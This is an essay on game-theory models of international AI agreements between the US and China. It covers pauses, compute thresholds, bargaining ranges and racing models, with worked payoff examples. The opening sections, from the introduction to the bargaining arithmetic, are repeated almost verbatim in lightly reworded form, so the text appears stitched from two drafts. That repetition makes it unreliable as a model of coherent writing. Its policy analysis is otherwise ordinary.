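# Modelling the states and companies that negotiate international AI agreements and joint projects

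## What it takes for an AI agreement to be reached and kept

An international AI agreement is a promise between governments, sometimes with companies as parties, about how they will build, test or use artificial intelligence. Proposals multiplied after the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and nearly all the ambitious ones depend on the United States and China, whose companies lead the field. Whether such a proposal could succeed depends partly on technical matters, such as whether an inspector can find a hidden data centre, and partly on what each party wants, what it gets if the talks fail, and whether it would comply afterwards. Scholars of arms control and trade have studied this kind of bargaining for decades, mostly with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

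### From a hotline to a joint laboratory

The least demanding proposal is a channel for warning the other side about serious AI incidents. A government gives up almost nothing by joining one, and it doesn't constrain anyone's research. The US and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Governments give up somewhat more when they share methods for testing advanced models, because explaining their tests reveals something about what they can measure and what worries them. The two countries also planned a dialogue for that purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

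Most proposals to limit AI development define the limit by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP), because chips are physical goods that come from a small number of suppliers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Many of these proposals require a developer above the threshold to pass safety evaluations before going further, and some add a higher threshold that nobody may cross.

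A verified pause stops all frontier AI development for a time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses a scenario called Plan A, in which the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains). They halt frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters and make their research visible.

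A joint project requires the most from its parties because they give up separate control of the most valuable systems. Scholefield and colleagues describe two versions. In one, a Multinational AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium would develop all models above 10²⁴ FLOP. In the other, a Joint AI Safety Laboratory would take over development at 10²³ FLOP. The laboratory's designer also proposes a ban on everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so one treaty can combine several of these steps.

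### Who is the player?

To predict which of these a government would accept, analysts write down an actor model, an explicit account of what that government wants, knows and can do. A full model names the players, the options open to each, the payoff each attaches to every outcome, the information each has, and what each believes about the others. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give a compact example in which two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. Each state can end up with a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe that ruins both. Neither is certain that superintelligence can be built, and each acts on its own estimate of the danger, which may be wrong. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sketches a richer model that would put numbers on each state's beliefs about risk, benefit and its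 chance of getting there first, but works through the considerations in words instead. Finke estimates that US models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and thinks the incentives may depend sensitively on that gap.

Analysts disagree about who the players are. Roussel and colleagues use states, and they justify having only two by how few places hold the necessary chips and talent. But much of the evidence cited about states concerns other actors. When the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a US moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage, it pointed to the chief executive of Alibaba, who had announced a plan for superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. That is a company's plan, which Beijing may or may not share. An agreement can also depend on individual leaders. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in person that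 humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and that understanding could weaken when either man leaves office.

The choice of players can change the diagnosis. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that during the arms talks of the 1950s, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw the arms race as costly, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not and could block concessions. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, James Fearon (1998) replies that the chiefs had no formal veto, though their testimony to Congress could sometimes amount to one. If Evangelista is right, a model with "the United States" as its single player gets the payoffs wrong. A workable rule is to count as a player anyone who could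 wreck the deal by refusing it.

### Four tests of feasibility

A realistic agreement has to pass four tests:

1. Every necessary party gains over its outside option, which is what it gets with no agreement.
2. The parties can agree on a division of the gains.
3. Once the deal is in force, compliance beats cheating.
4. Each negotiator can get the deal approved at home. (Political scientists call the set of deals that would pass a win-set.)

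Which parties an agreement needs depends on how long it must last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with very strict limits on AI development, estimates that a US pause on its own would gain around six months, the time the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up. A US–China agreement without global enforcement would likely last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The two countries might therefore be enough for a one-year pause, but for a ten-year pause they would also have to bring in or hold back everyone else, which the paper expects they could do.

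To illustrate the first test, suppose cooperation is worth 100 in total to two governments, A and B. Without a deal, A would get 40 and B 35, so cooperation adds 25 for them to divide. The bargaining range is the set of deals that leave every necessary party at least as well off as its outside option would. Here it includes any split that gives A between 40 and 65 and B the rest. Sharing the 25 evenly gives A 52.5 and B 47.5, but the split need not be even, and A would prefer 60.

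If A comes to believe that it would get 70 by going alone, perhaps because its engineers report a breakthrough, the outside options sum to 105 and no division of 100 can satisfy both sides. This happens whenever A's estimate exceeds 65, whether or not the estimate is correct. The 2026 talks showed a hint of this reasoning. In September, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

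Concessions from B cannot make a deal possible, because they only redistribute the total of 100. Either that total or A's estimate of 70 has to change. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the US and China tell each other where their major data centres are and what their internal systems can do, which could change A's estimate. If the estimate falls to 55, there is 10 to divide; if it falls back to 40, there is the full 25 again. But the information could also confirm that A really is far ahead, and then there would still be no deal that both sides would accept. Roussel and colleagues point to earlier work by Armstrong and co-authors in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely, because the competitors skimp on safety. On this arithmetic, I would not expect disclosure to help unless the more confident side is overconfident.

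## What it takes for an AI agreement to be reached and kept

An international AI agreement is a promise between governments, sometimes with companies as parties, about how they will build, test or use artificial intelligence. Proposals multiplied after the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and nearly all the ambitious ones depend on the United States and China, whose companies lead the field. Whether a proposal could become an agreement depends partly on technical questions, such as whether inspectors can find a hidden data centre, and partly on what each party wants, what it gets if the talks fail, and whether it would comply afterwards. Scholars of arms control and trade have studied these bargaining questions for decades, often using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

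### From a hotline to a joint laboratory

The least demanding proposal is a channel for warning the other side about serious AI incidents, which requires almost nothing from a government and doesn't restrict anyone's research. The US and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Sharing methods for testing advanced models is somewhat more demanding, because a government that explains its tests reveals something about what it can measure and what worries it. The two countries also planned a dialogue for that purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

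Most proposals to limit AI development define the limit by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP), because chips are physical goods from a small number of suppliers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread. Many of these proposals require a developer above the threshold to pass safety evaluations before going further, and some add a higher threshold that nobody may cross.

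A verified pause stops frontier AI development for a time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses Plan A, a scenario in which the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains). They halt frontier development in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters and make their research visible.

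Parties give up the most in a joint project, because they no longer have separate control of the most valuable systems. Scholefield and colleagues describe two versions. A Multinational AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium would develop all models above 10²⁴ FLOP. A Joint AI Safety Laboratory would take over development at 10²³ FLOP, and its designer also proposes banning all models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One treaty can therefore combine several of these steps.

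### Who is the player?

To predict which of these a government would accept, analysts write an actor model, an explicit account of what that government wants, knows and can do. A full model specifies the players, their options, the payoff each attaches to every outcome, the information each has, and what each believes about the others. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give a compact example in which two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. Each state ends up with a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe that ruins both, and neither knows for certain that anyone can build superintelligence. Each acts on its own estimate of the danger, which may be wrong. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sketches a richer model, with numbers for each state's beliefs about risk, benefit and its chance of getting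 there first, but works through the considerations in words instead. Finke estimates that US AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and thinks the incentives may depend sensitively on that gap.

Analysts disagree about whom to model as the players in a negotiation. Roussel and colleagues model only two states, on the grounds that few places have the necessary chips and talent. But much of the evidence people cite about states concerns other actors. When the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a US moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage, it cited the announcement by Alibaba's chief executive of a plan for superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. The Chinese government may or may not share that company's plan. Individual leaders may matter too. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting that humans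 should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an understanding could weaken when either man leaves office.

The choice of who counts as a player can change the diagnosis. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that in the arms talks of the 1950s, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, saw the arms race as costly, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not and could block concessions. James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, replies that the chiefs had no formal veto, though their testimony to Congress could sometimes amount to one. If Evangelista is right, a model that treats the United States as a single player gets the payoffs wrong. A workable rule is to count as a player anyone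 whose refusal could wreck the deal.

### Four tests of feasibility

A realistic agreement has to pass four tests:

1. Every necessary party gains over its outside option, which is what it gets with no agreement.
2. The parties can agree on a division of the gains.
3. Once the deal is in force, compliance beats cheating.
4. Each negotiator can win approval for the deal at home. (Political scientists call the set of deals that would pass a win-set.)

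Which parties an agreement needs depends on how long it must last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with very strict limits on development, estimates that a US pause on its own would be useful for around six months, until the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US–China agreement without global enforcement would likely last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The two countries might therefore be enough for a one-year pause, but they would be enough for a ten-year pause only if they could bring in or hold back everyone else, which the paper expects they could.

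Suppose cooperation is worth 100 in total to two governments, A and B, and that without a deal A would get 40 and B would get 35. Cooperation then produces a surplus of 25 for them to divide. Any split that gives A more than 40 but less than 65, with the rest going to B, passes the test of gain because it leaves both better off. These splits form the bargaining range, the set of deals that every necessary party prefers to its outside option. Dividing the surplus evenly would give A 52.5 and B 47.5, but the governments need not divide it evenly, and A would prefer a deal that gives it 60.

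Now suppose A comes to believe that it would get 70 by going alone, perhaps because its engineers report a breakthrough. The outside options then sum to 105, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. The range closes once A's estimate reaches 65, whether or not the estimate is true. There was a hint of this reasoning in the 2026 talks. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

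Concessions from B cannot rescue the deal, because they only redistribute the total of 100. Either that total or A's estimate of 70 has to change. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the US and China tell each other where their major data centres are and what their internal systems can do, which could change A's estimate. If the estimate falls to 55, there is 10 to divide, and if it falls back to 40, the whole 25 returns. Disclosure reopens the range only when the more confident side is overconfident, so if it confirms that A really is far ahead, the range stays closed. Roussel and colleagues point to earlier work by Armstrong and co-authors in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely, because the competitors skimp on safety.

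### Three games and their remedies

The arithmetic so far leaves out the possibility that either side might break the deal. Analysts study compliance using small games in which each side chooses between two moves, which here are restraining its AI development and racing. In the tables, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and A's number comes first. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

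| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Reassurance does not help, because A races even if it is certain that B will hold back, so the remedy is a penalty for racing. If the payoffs are amounts as well as ranks, the expected penalty for racing against a restrained partner has to exceed 1, so a penalty of 2 works only if inspectors catch the cheat more than half the time.

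| Trust game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the trust game, also called a stag hunt, each side's best reply is to do what the other does, so both restraining and both racing are equilibria. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a trust game, because the race is so dangerous that each side would rather both held back. With the numbers above, A restrains once it is more than 50 percent confident that B will. Inspections that raise A's confidence from 40 to 60 percent therefore lead it to restrain, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the same inspections don't change A's choice unless racing is penalised. A large enough penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, but each side then still needs assurance that the other will restrain.

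| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides, and in each of the stable outcomes in the table one side gives way. Each side therefore tries to convince the other that it cannot stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) describes a similar situation, in which states disable any rival AI project that threatens to dominate them. If one side presses on and the other strikes, both face escalation. Confidence that the other side will restrain encourages racing, since A's best move is to race once it is more than 50 percent sure that B will restrain. It helps to agree in advance on a procedure for both to stop together and to have a line of communication that stays open in a crisis, so a hotline is more valuable in chicken than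 in a prisoner's dilemma.

It is often unclear which game the parties are in. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match the AI risks in an MIT repository to six standard games. The model classified 604 of the 1,612 risks as involving strategic interaction and matched each of those to about three games. Its instructions were to match generously, so three probably overstates the ambiguity. But Fearon had made much the same complaint about arms control and trade, that most of the argument goes into deciding what the preferences are and the game adds little after that.

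### Why a long future cuts both ways

Fearon's larger objection is that a two-by-two table leaves out bargaining. Negotiators can write any treaty in many ways, and the parties rank the versions differently. His model therefore has two phases. First, two states each hold out for their preferred version of the deal, losing *c* per year while they have no agreement. When one gives in, they begin to cooperate, and from then on each can cheat. A state that cheats gains *a* per year for the Δ years the other side takes to detect it and respond, and then cooperation ends for good. Leaders discount the future at a rate *r* per year; a low *r* means they care a great deal about later years.

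A state that gets *z* per year from the deal will keep it as long as

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)]

With *a* = 10, *c* = 1, a discount rate of 10 percent and a deal worth 1 per year in total, a state that gets half the benefits complies if its partner would catch it cheating within about 18 months. For a state that gets only a fifth, the limit is about 14 months, so lopsided deals need faster inspection. Halving the discount rate doubles both limits. This is the familiar half of the argument, that a long future makes cheating less attractive. It assumes that the victim can still retaliate. Fearon notes that in a civil war, a faction that seizes power by one betrayal may leave its opponents too weak to do so. A decisive lead in AI could also leave rivals too weak to retaliate, creating a commitment problem.

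The bargaining phase runs the other way. Leaders who care about later years value the better version of the deal more, because they will enjoy it for longer, and they mind the wait less. If the two versions are worth *x* and *y* to the state that prefers *x*, the average delay when the parties do not settle at once is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

and it grows without limit as *r* approaches zero. In Fearon's own example the worse version improves on no deal by 5 and the better version by 6. At a discount rate of 10 percent the parties settle within a year about 63 percent of the time, even in the slowest equilibrium. Put 5 percent into the same formula and the chance drops to 39 percent, with an average wait of two years. Doubling the yearly cost of having no deal, with the rate back at 10 percent, lifts it to 86 percent. So anything that makes the absence of an agreement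 more painful for both sides should hurry them along.

Fearon's evidence is historical and fairly loose. Dulles argued in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms output forever, which gave the United States a reason to hold out. Serious bargaining came later, over things each side could check for itself, first atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 and then missile systems once satellites could monitor them. Fearon would expect this, because states have no reason to bargain hard over the terms of a deal they think is unenforceable. They talk about monitoring, sign something vague, or stay away from negotiations. So if negotiators rarely quarrel about cheating, that is weak evidence that cheating does not matter.

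The delay result also assumes that only two deals are possible. If the parties can propose any compromise and know each other's costs, standard models predict immediate agreement; if they hide their costs, the models can predict either immediate agreement or delay. Still, the theory suggests that parties would settle sooner on an agreement with a shorter term, because holding out wastes a larger share of the gains when they last only a few years. Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation works out when development could safely resume, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. But, as Finke also points out, an expiry date lets developers who expect no renewal spend the end of the term preparing to race.

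## When a state prefers a mutual pause to a race

Whether two governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game depends on how much each expects to gain by reaching advanced AI first and how much it fears losing control of the technology. Researchers have modelled these quantities since 2013. In the earliest model, a catastrophe could not be worse than losing to a bitter enemy, so competitors had little reason to stop. Later models drop that limit, and in some, a state can prefer a mutual pause purely out of self-interest.

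### Cutting corners to win

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and avoids disaster, where *e* stands for enmity.

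If μ is 2, capability can vary twice as much as safety. For two teams with the maximum enmity of 1, the formulas then give a 33 percent chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each also knows the other's. If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, both choose full safety and the danger disappears. Halving the enmity lowers the 33 and 42 percent risks to 19 and 23 percent. With five teams at full enmity, both risks are about 67 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between rivals and merging their projects.

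At full enmity, however, a team values a rival's success at 0, the same as a disaster. The model cannot represent a government that thinks human extinction would be far worse than its rival's supremacy.

### What it is worth to arrive first

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, models the harm from the catastrophe as a separate term, *c*. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI first, and it gets *A* while the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries lose *c*.

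Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 20 percent. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| What the country does | *c* = 1 | *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the baseline, as does its rival | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates alone | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Accelerates, as does its rival | 5 | 2 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is 1 and a trust game when *c* is 4. In general the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

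(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the expected gain from accelerating when the rival doesn't, which is 2.4 here. Narrowing the difference between the payoffs for first and second place lowers this gain. For example, raising the payoff for second place from 2 to 7 would turn even the *c* = 1 case into a trust game.

A higher *c* never rules out the race, though. Once one country accelerates, both bear the cost, so the other can join in without adding to it and raise its own chance of being first from 20 to 50 percent. Even if *c* were 1,000, the best reply to an accelerating rival would be to accelerate. This follows from the assumption that two reckless programmes are no more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues list among the assumptions to relax. If the second programme raised the shared cost by more than 2.4, a country would hold back when its rival raced. If the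 cost of a lone programme were also less than 2.4, the game would become chicken.

AI development also happens in steps, so the report lets the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. With probability *p* it doesn't arrive in a given round, and each country collects an interim return from ordinary AI progress. Call that return *g* when both are careful, *d* when both accelerate and *f* for a country that accelerates alone. If both countries threaten to accelerate for good after any breach, they can keep to the baseline as long as

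*c* + (*g* − *d*)*p*/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*f* − *d*)

This example uses the earlier numbers with *c* = 1, and sets *g*, *d* and *f* to 1, 0.8 and 1.5. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a state that breaches the agreement loses 2.8 and gains about 0.9, so cooperation holds. Cooperation breaks down once the chance of arrival passes about 37 percent a round, because too little time is left to punish a breach. A treaty that works while AGI looks distant could therefore fail as AGI gets close, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

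The argument also requires *g* to exceed *d*, meaning that two careful countries must get higher returns than two racing ones before AGI arrives. That could be true if haste causes accidents or duplicates work. If racing brings higher returns during that period, a long wait makes cooperation harder. The report doesn't estimate either return.

### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues add a leader and a follower to the picture. The capability gap between them is Δ. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, so *W* = 1 means that the winner takes everything. Losing control of superintelligence costs both states *C*, which can be greater than 1. If both states follow the same policy, the leader wins with probability

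*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where σ is technological uncertainty. Pausing means full safety (*s* = 1), while racing means *s* = 0.85, a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. The authors chose 15 percent after looking at surveys of AI researchers, which vary a good deal. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^*b*, where *b* = (1 − *s*)/σ. With σ = 0.1 that is a factor of about 4.5.

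Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both choose the same policy. It prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)](1 − e^(−*b*))*L* − 1

and prefers to pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)](e^*b* − 1)*L* − 1

Applied to the leader and the follower in turn, the two formulas give four thresholds. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 they come to:

| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
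|---|---|---|
| Either state, no gap | *C* above 1.59 | *C* above 8.86 |
| Leader, gap of 0.2 | always | *C* above 1.35 |
| Follower, gap of 0.2 | *C* above 3.56 | *C* above 16.38 |

At parity, two pausing states have an even chance of winning safely, so each expects 0.5. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning to 82 percent but takes on the 15 percent risk. Racing therefore gives it an expected 0.57 if *C* is 1, so it races, but only 0.45 if *C* is 2, so it keeps to the pause.

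Pausing alone is a much worse trade-off. It cuts the state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 percent, because the rival keeps racing and will probably win. A state would accept this only if it feared catastrophe enormously.

The four "worlds" are the combinations of these best replies. At parity, both states race if *C* is below 1.59 (preemption). Between 1.59 and 8.86 they are in a trust game, as Katzke and Futerman also hold, and above 8.86 each state pauses whatever the other does (safe harmony). With a gap of 0.2, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both paused. At that gap, if *C* is 2, the leader pauses and the follower races (subversion). Racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, which for the follower outweighs the danger.

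Reassurance is the remedy for a trust game, but it doesn't help in subversion, where the follower races because it already believes the leader will pause. Offering the follower a benefit for pausing could work. At *C* = 2, the follower expects about 0.21 from racing and 0.12 from pausing, while the leader expects 0.88 if the follower pauses and 0.51 if it races. The leader could give the follower a benefit worth 0.1 and still be much better off than in a race, provided the follower then paused.

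The formulas also imply that at these settings the trust game disappears once the gap Δ exceeds about 0.13. Finke estimates that US models are about seven months ahead, but the paper gives no way to convert months into Δ, so we can't use this estimate to determine whether the gap between the US and China exceeds that threshold.

The thresholds fall sharply when the stakes are lower or the outcome of the race is less certain. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds at parity drop from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 instead, they drop to 0.76 and 2.16. The paper describes σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas someone always wins. σ actually measures how often luck overcomes a lead, and when luck matters more, cutting corners helps less.

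### What the pause is assumed to achieve

In this model, a mutual pause still ends with one state winning the race, and the winner's system is completely safe. This may make pausing look better than it is. If the winner after a pause still faced a 5 percent risk, and racing brought the same gain in speed as before, the threshold for joining a mutual pause at parity would rise from 1.59 to about 2.7. If the pause meant nobody built superintelligence, and a state valued that outcome at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the threshold would be 3.2.

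A pause may reduce the danger without removing it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of having existing models in use. Stopping capability research halts the danger from training, but the danger from existing models keeps accumulating each month, although safety research can continue during the pause and reduce it. The value of a pause to a government therefore depends on how dangerous its models already are when it stops and on how productive the safety research is.

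### Knowing how close the rival is

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines whether two rivals would be safer if they knew each other's capabilities. It keeps most of the 2013 model but lets the weaker side sometimes win by luck. A race is more "decisive" the less often this happens. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because giving up a little safety greatly increases a side's chance of winning.

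Openness can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because both expect the leader to win, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In the main numerical example, openness makes the race more dangerous when decisiveness is above about 6 and safer when it is lower.

Decisiveness is the same quantity as 1/σ in the model of Roussel and colleagues. Their two main settings, σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, correspond to a decisiveness of 10 and 5, which fall on opposite sides of the line. The comparison is rough because the other assumptions differ, but it is relevant to disclosure between rivals. *The Closing Window* advises the US and China to tell each other what their internal systems can do. If both expect a small lead to settle everything and the disclosure shows that they are nearly level, they may race harder.

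The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four cases, each chosen to fit one combination of open or secret capabilities and a large or small gap, so the cases can illustrate the theory but can't test it. In the 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the US built up quickly. By 1961 the US had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the US sped up its satellite programme in response. Both a false belief and a true one therefore led to a faster race, though Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the two cases differently.

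### When greater danger doesn't slow anyone down

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much bleaker result than Roussel's. In the model, whoever deploys AGI first bears a cost *I* and, if the system is aligned, wins a prize *V*. If the system is misaligned, both sides lose *D*. A state that expects its rival to deploy is equally likely to lose *D* whether it leads or follows, so *D* does not affect its choice between the two.

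Suppose *I* is 10, the chance of alignment is 85 percent, and second place is worth nothing. A state would then rather lead than follow if the prize exceeds about 12, whether the loss from a catastrophe would be 200 or 2,000. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 47 in the first case and 365 in the second. Tan calls the range between 12 and the higher threshold in each case the suicide region, where a state deploys even though it expects a net loss. The region widens as the loss from a catastrophe grows.

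This is less of a contradiction than it looks. In the RAND model, too, a country should accelerate against an accelerating rival at any *c*. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the shared danger is nearly the same whether or not a country pauses against such a rival, because pausing alone removes only three percentage points of it. In all three models, fear seldom stops a state whose rival is certain to carry on. The models differ on whether the two could stop together. Tan attributes the difference from the RAND result to timing, since the RAND countries choose before the race begins and Tan's are already racing. But Tan compares only leading with following and leaves out the case in which both wait. In Tan's equation, the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research, so both sides could gain from waiting if each could count on the other to wait.

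Sharing the prize also helps, though a token share for the loser would do very little. In the example with a catastrophe costing 200, the suicide region closes if the follower gets about 43 percent of the prize. If the catastrophe costs 2,000, the share has to be 49 percent.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the assumption that winning brings lasting domination. A rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, and slow progress in robotics could delay any military advantage. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Based on their objections, they lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 and the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

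That is true only in the strict sense. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint both pay 3; if the rival races, racing pays 1 and restraint 0. Racing is never worse, so a government with the slightest doubt about its rival would still race. The case for restraint therefore needs more than these payoffs, and the paper gives two further reasons. Cooperation brings benefits of its own, and a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If mutual restraint is worth even slightly more than 3, the matrix becomes a trust game. The paper warns against reading much into its numbers beyond their order, but this change depends only on the order.

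States might also interfere with each other's projects. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the US and China and finds that mutual cooperation produces the most growth but both sides choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse, although repeated play can have the opposite effect in Abraham and colleagues' work. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

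If governments expect mutual sabotage, both sides' outside options are worse, which widens the bargaining range. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND project, argues that the threat of sabotage central to *Superintelligence Strategy* isn't credible. If that's right, the leader has less to fear from going ahead, and the range is narrower than Root's result suggests.

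### What do governments believe?

Roussel and colleagues end hopefully, arguing that the perceived harm from losing control is rising and that the conditions for a pause may be closer than people think. They cite the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, and the statement two months later that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They also cite polls, including one in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity. Their examples of government action are President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed.

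None of this evidence measures *C*, which compares the harm of losing control with the benefit of winning safely. The letters show what researchers and executives were willing to sign. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, and their companies kept building stronger models. Polls matter if voters press the issue, but a respondent who says AI is dangerous may still want their own country to develop it first. Summits give the most direct evidence of official beliefs, though governments gave up very little by signing the Bletchley declaration.

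Some official evidence also supports the opposite conclusion. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July the White House published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. Such documents are as much political messaging as the summit declarations were, but they are at least as strong evidence of a high *W* as Bletchley is of a high *C*. Better evidence would be a government giving up something valuable to reduce the risk, for example by delaying a military system or leaving large data centres idle.

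A government that takes extinction literally would probably put *C* far above 1.59, so governments may disagree about the probability of a catastrophe rather than its severity. The model fixes that probability at 15 percent for everyone. If the speed gained by racing stays the same, a state at parity joins a mutual pause when the perceived risk multiplied by (1 + *C*) reaches about 0.39. *C* therefore has to be 6.8 at a risk of 5 percent, and 38 at a risk of 1 percent. An official who accepts every warning about how bad a catastrophe would be, but thinks it very unlikely, may still choose to race. Research that narrows the disagreement about probability could then do more for a pause than further descriptions of the worst case.

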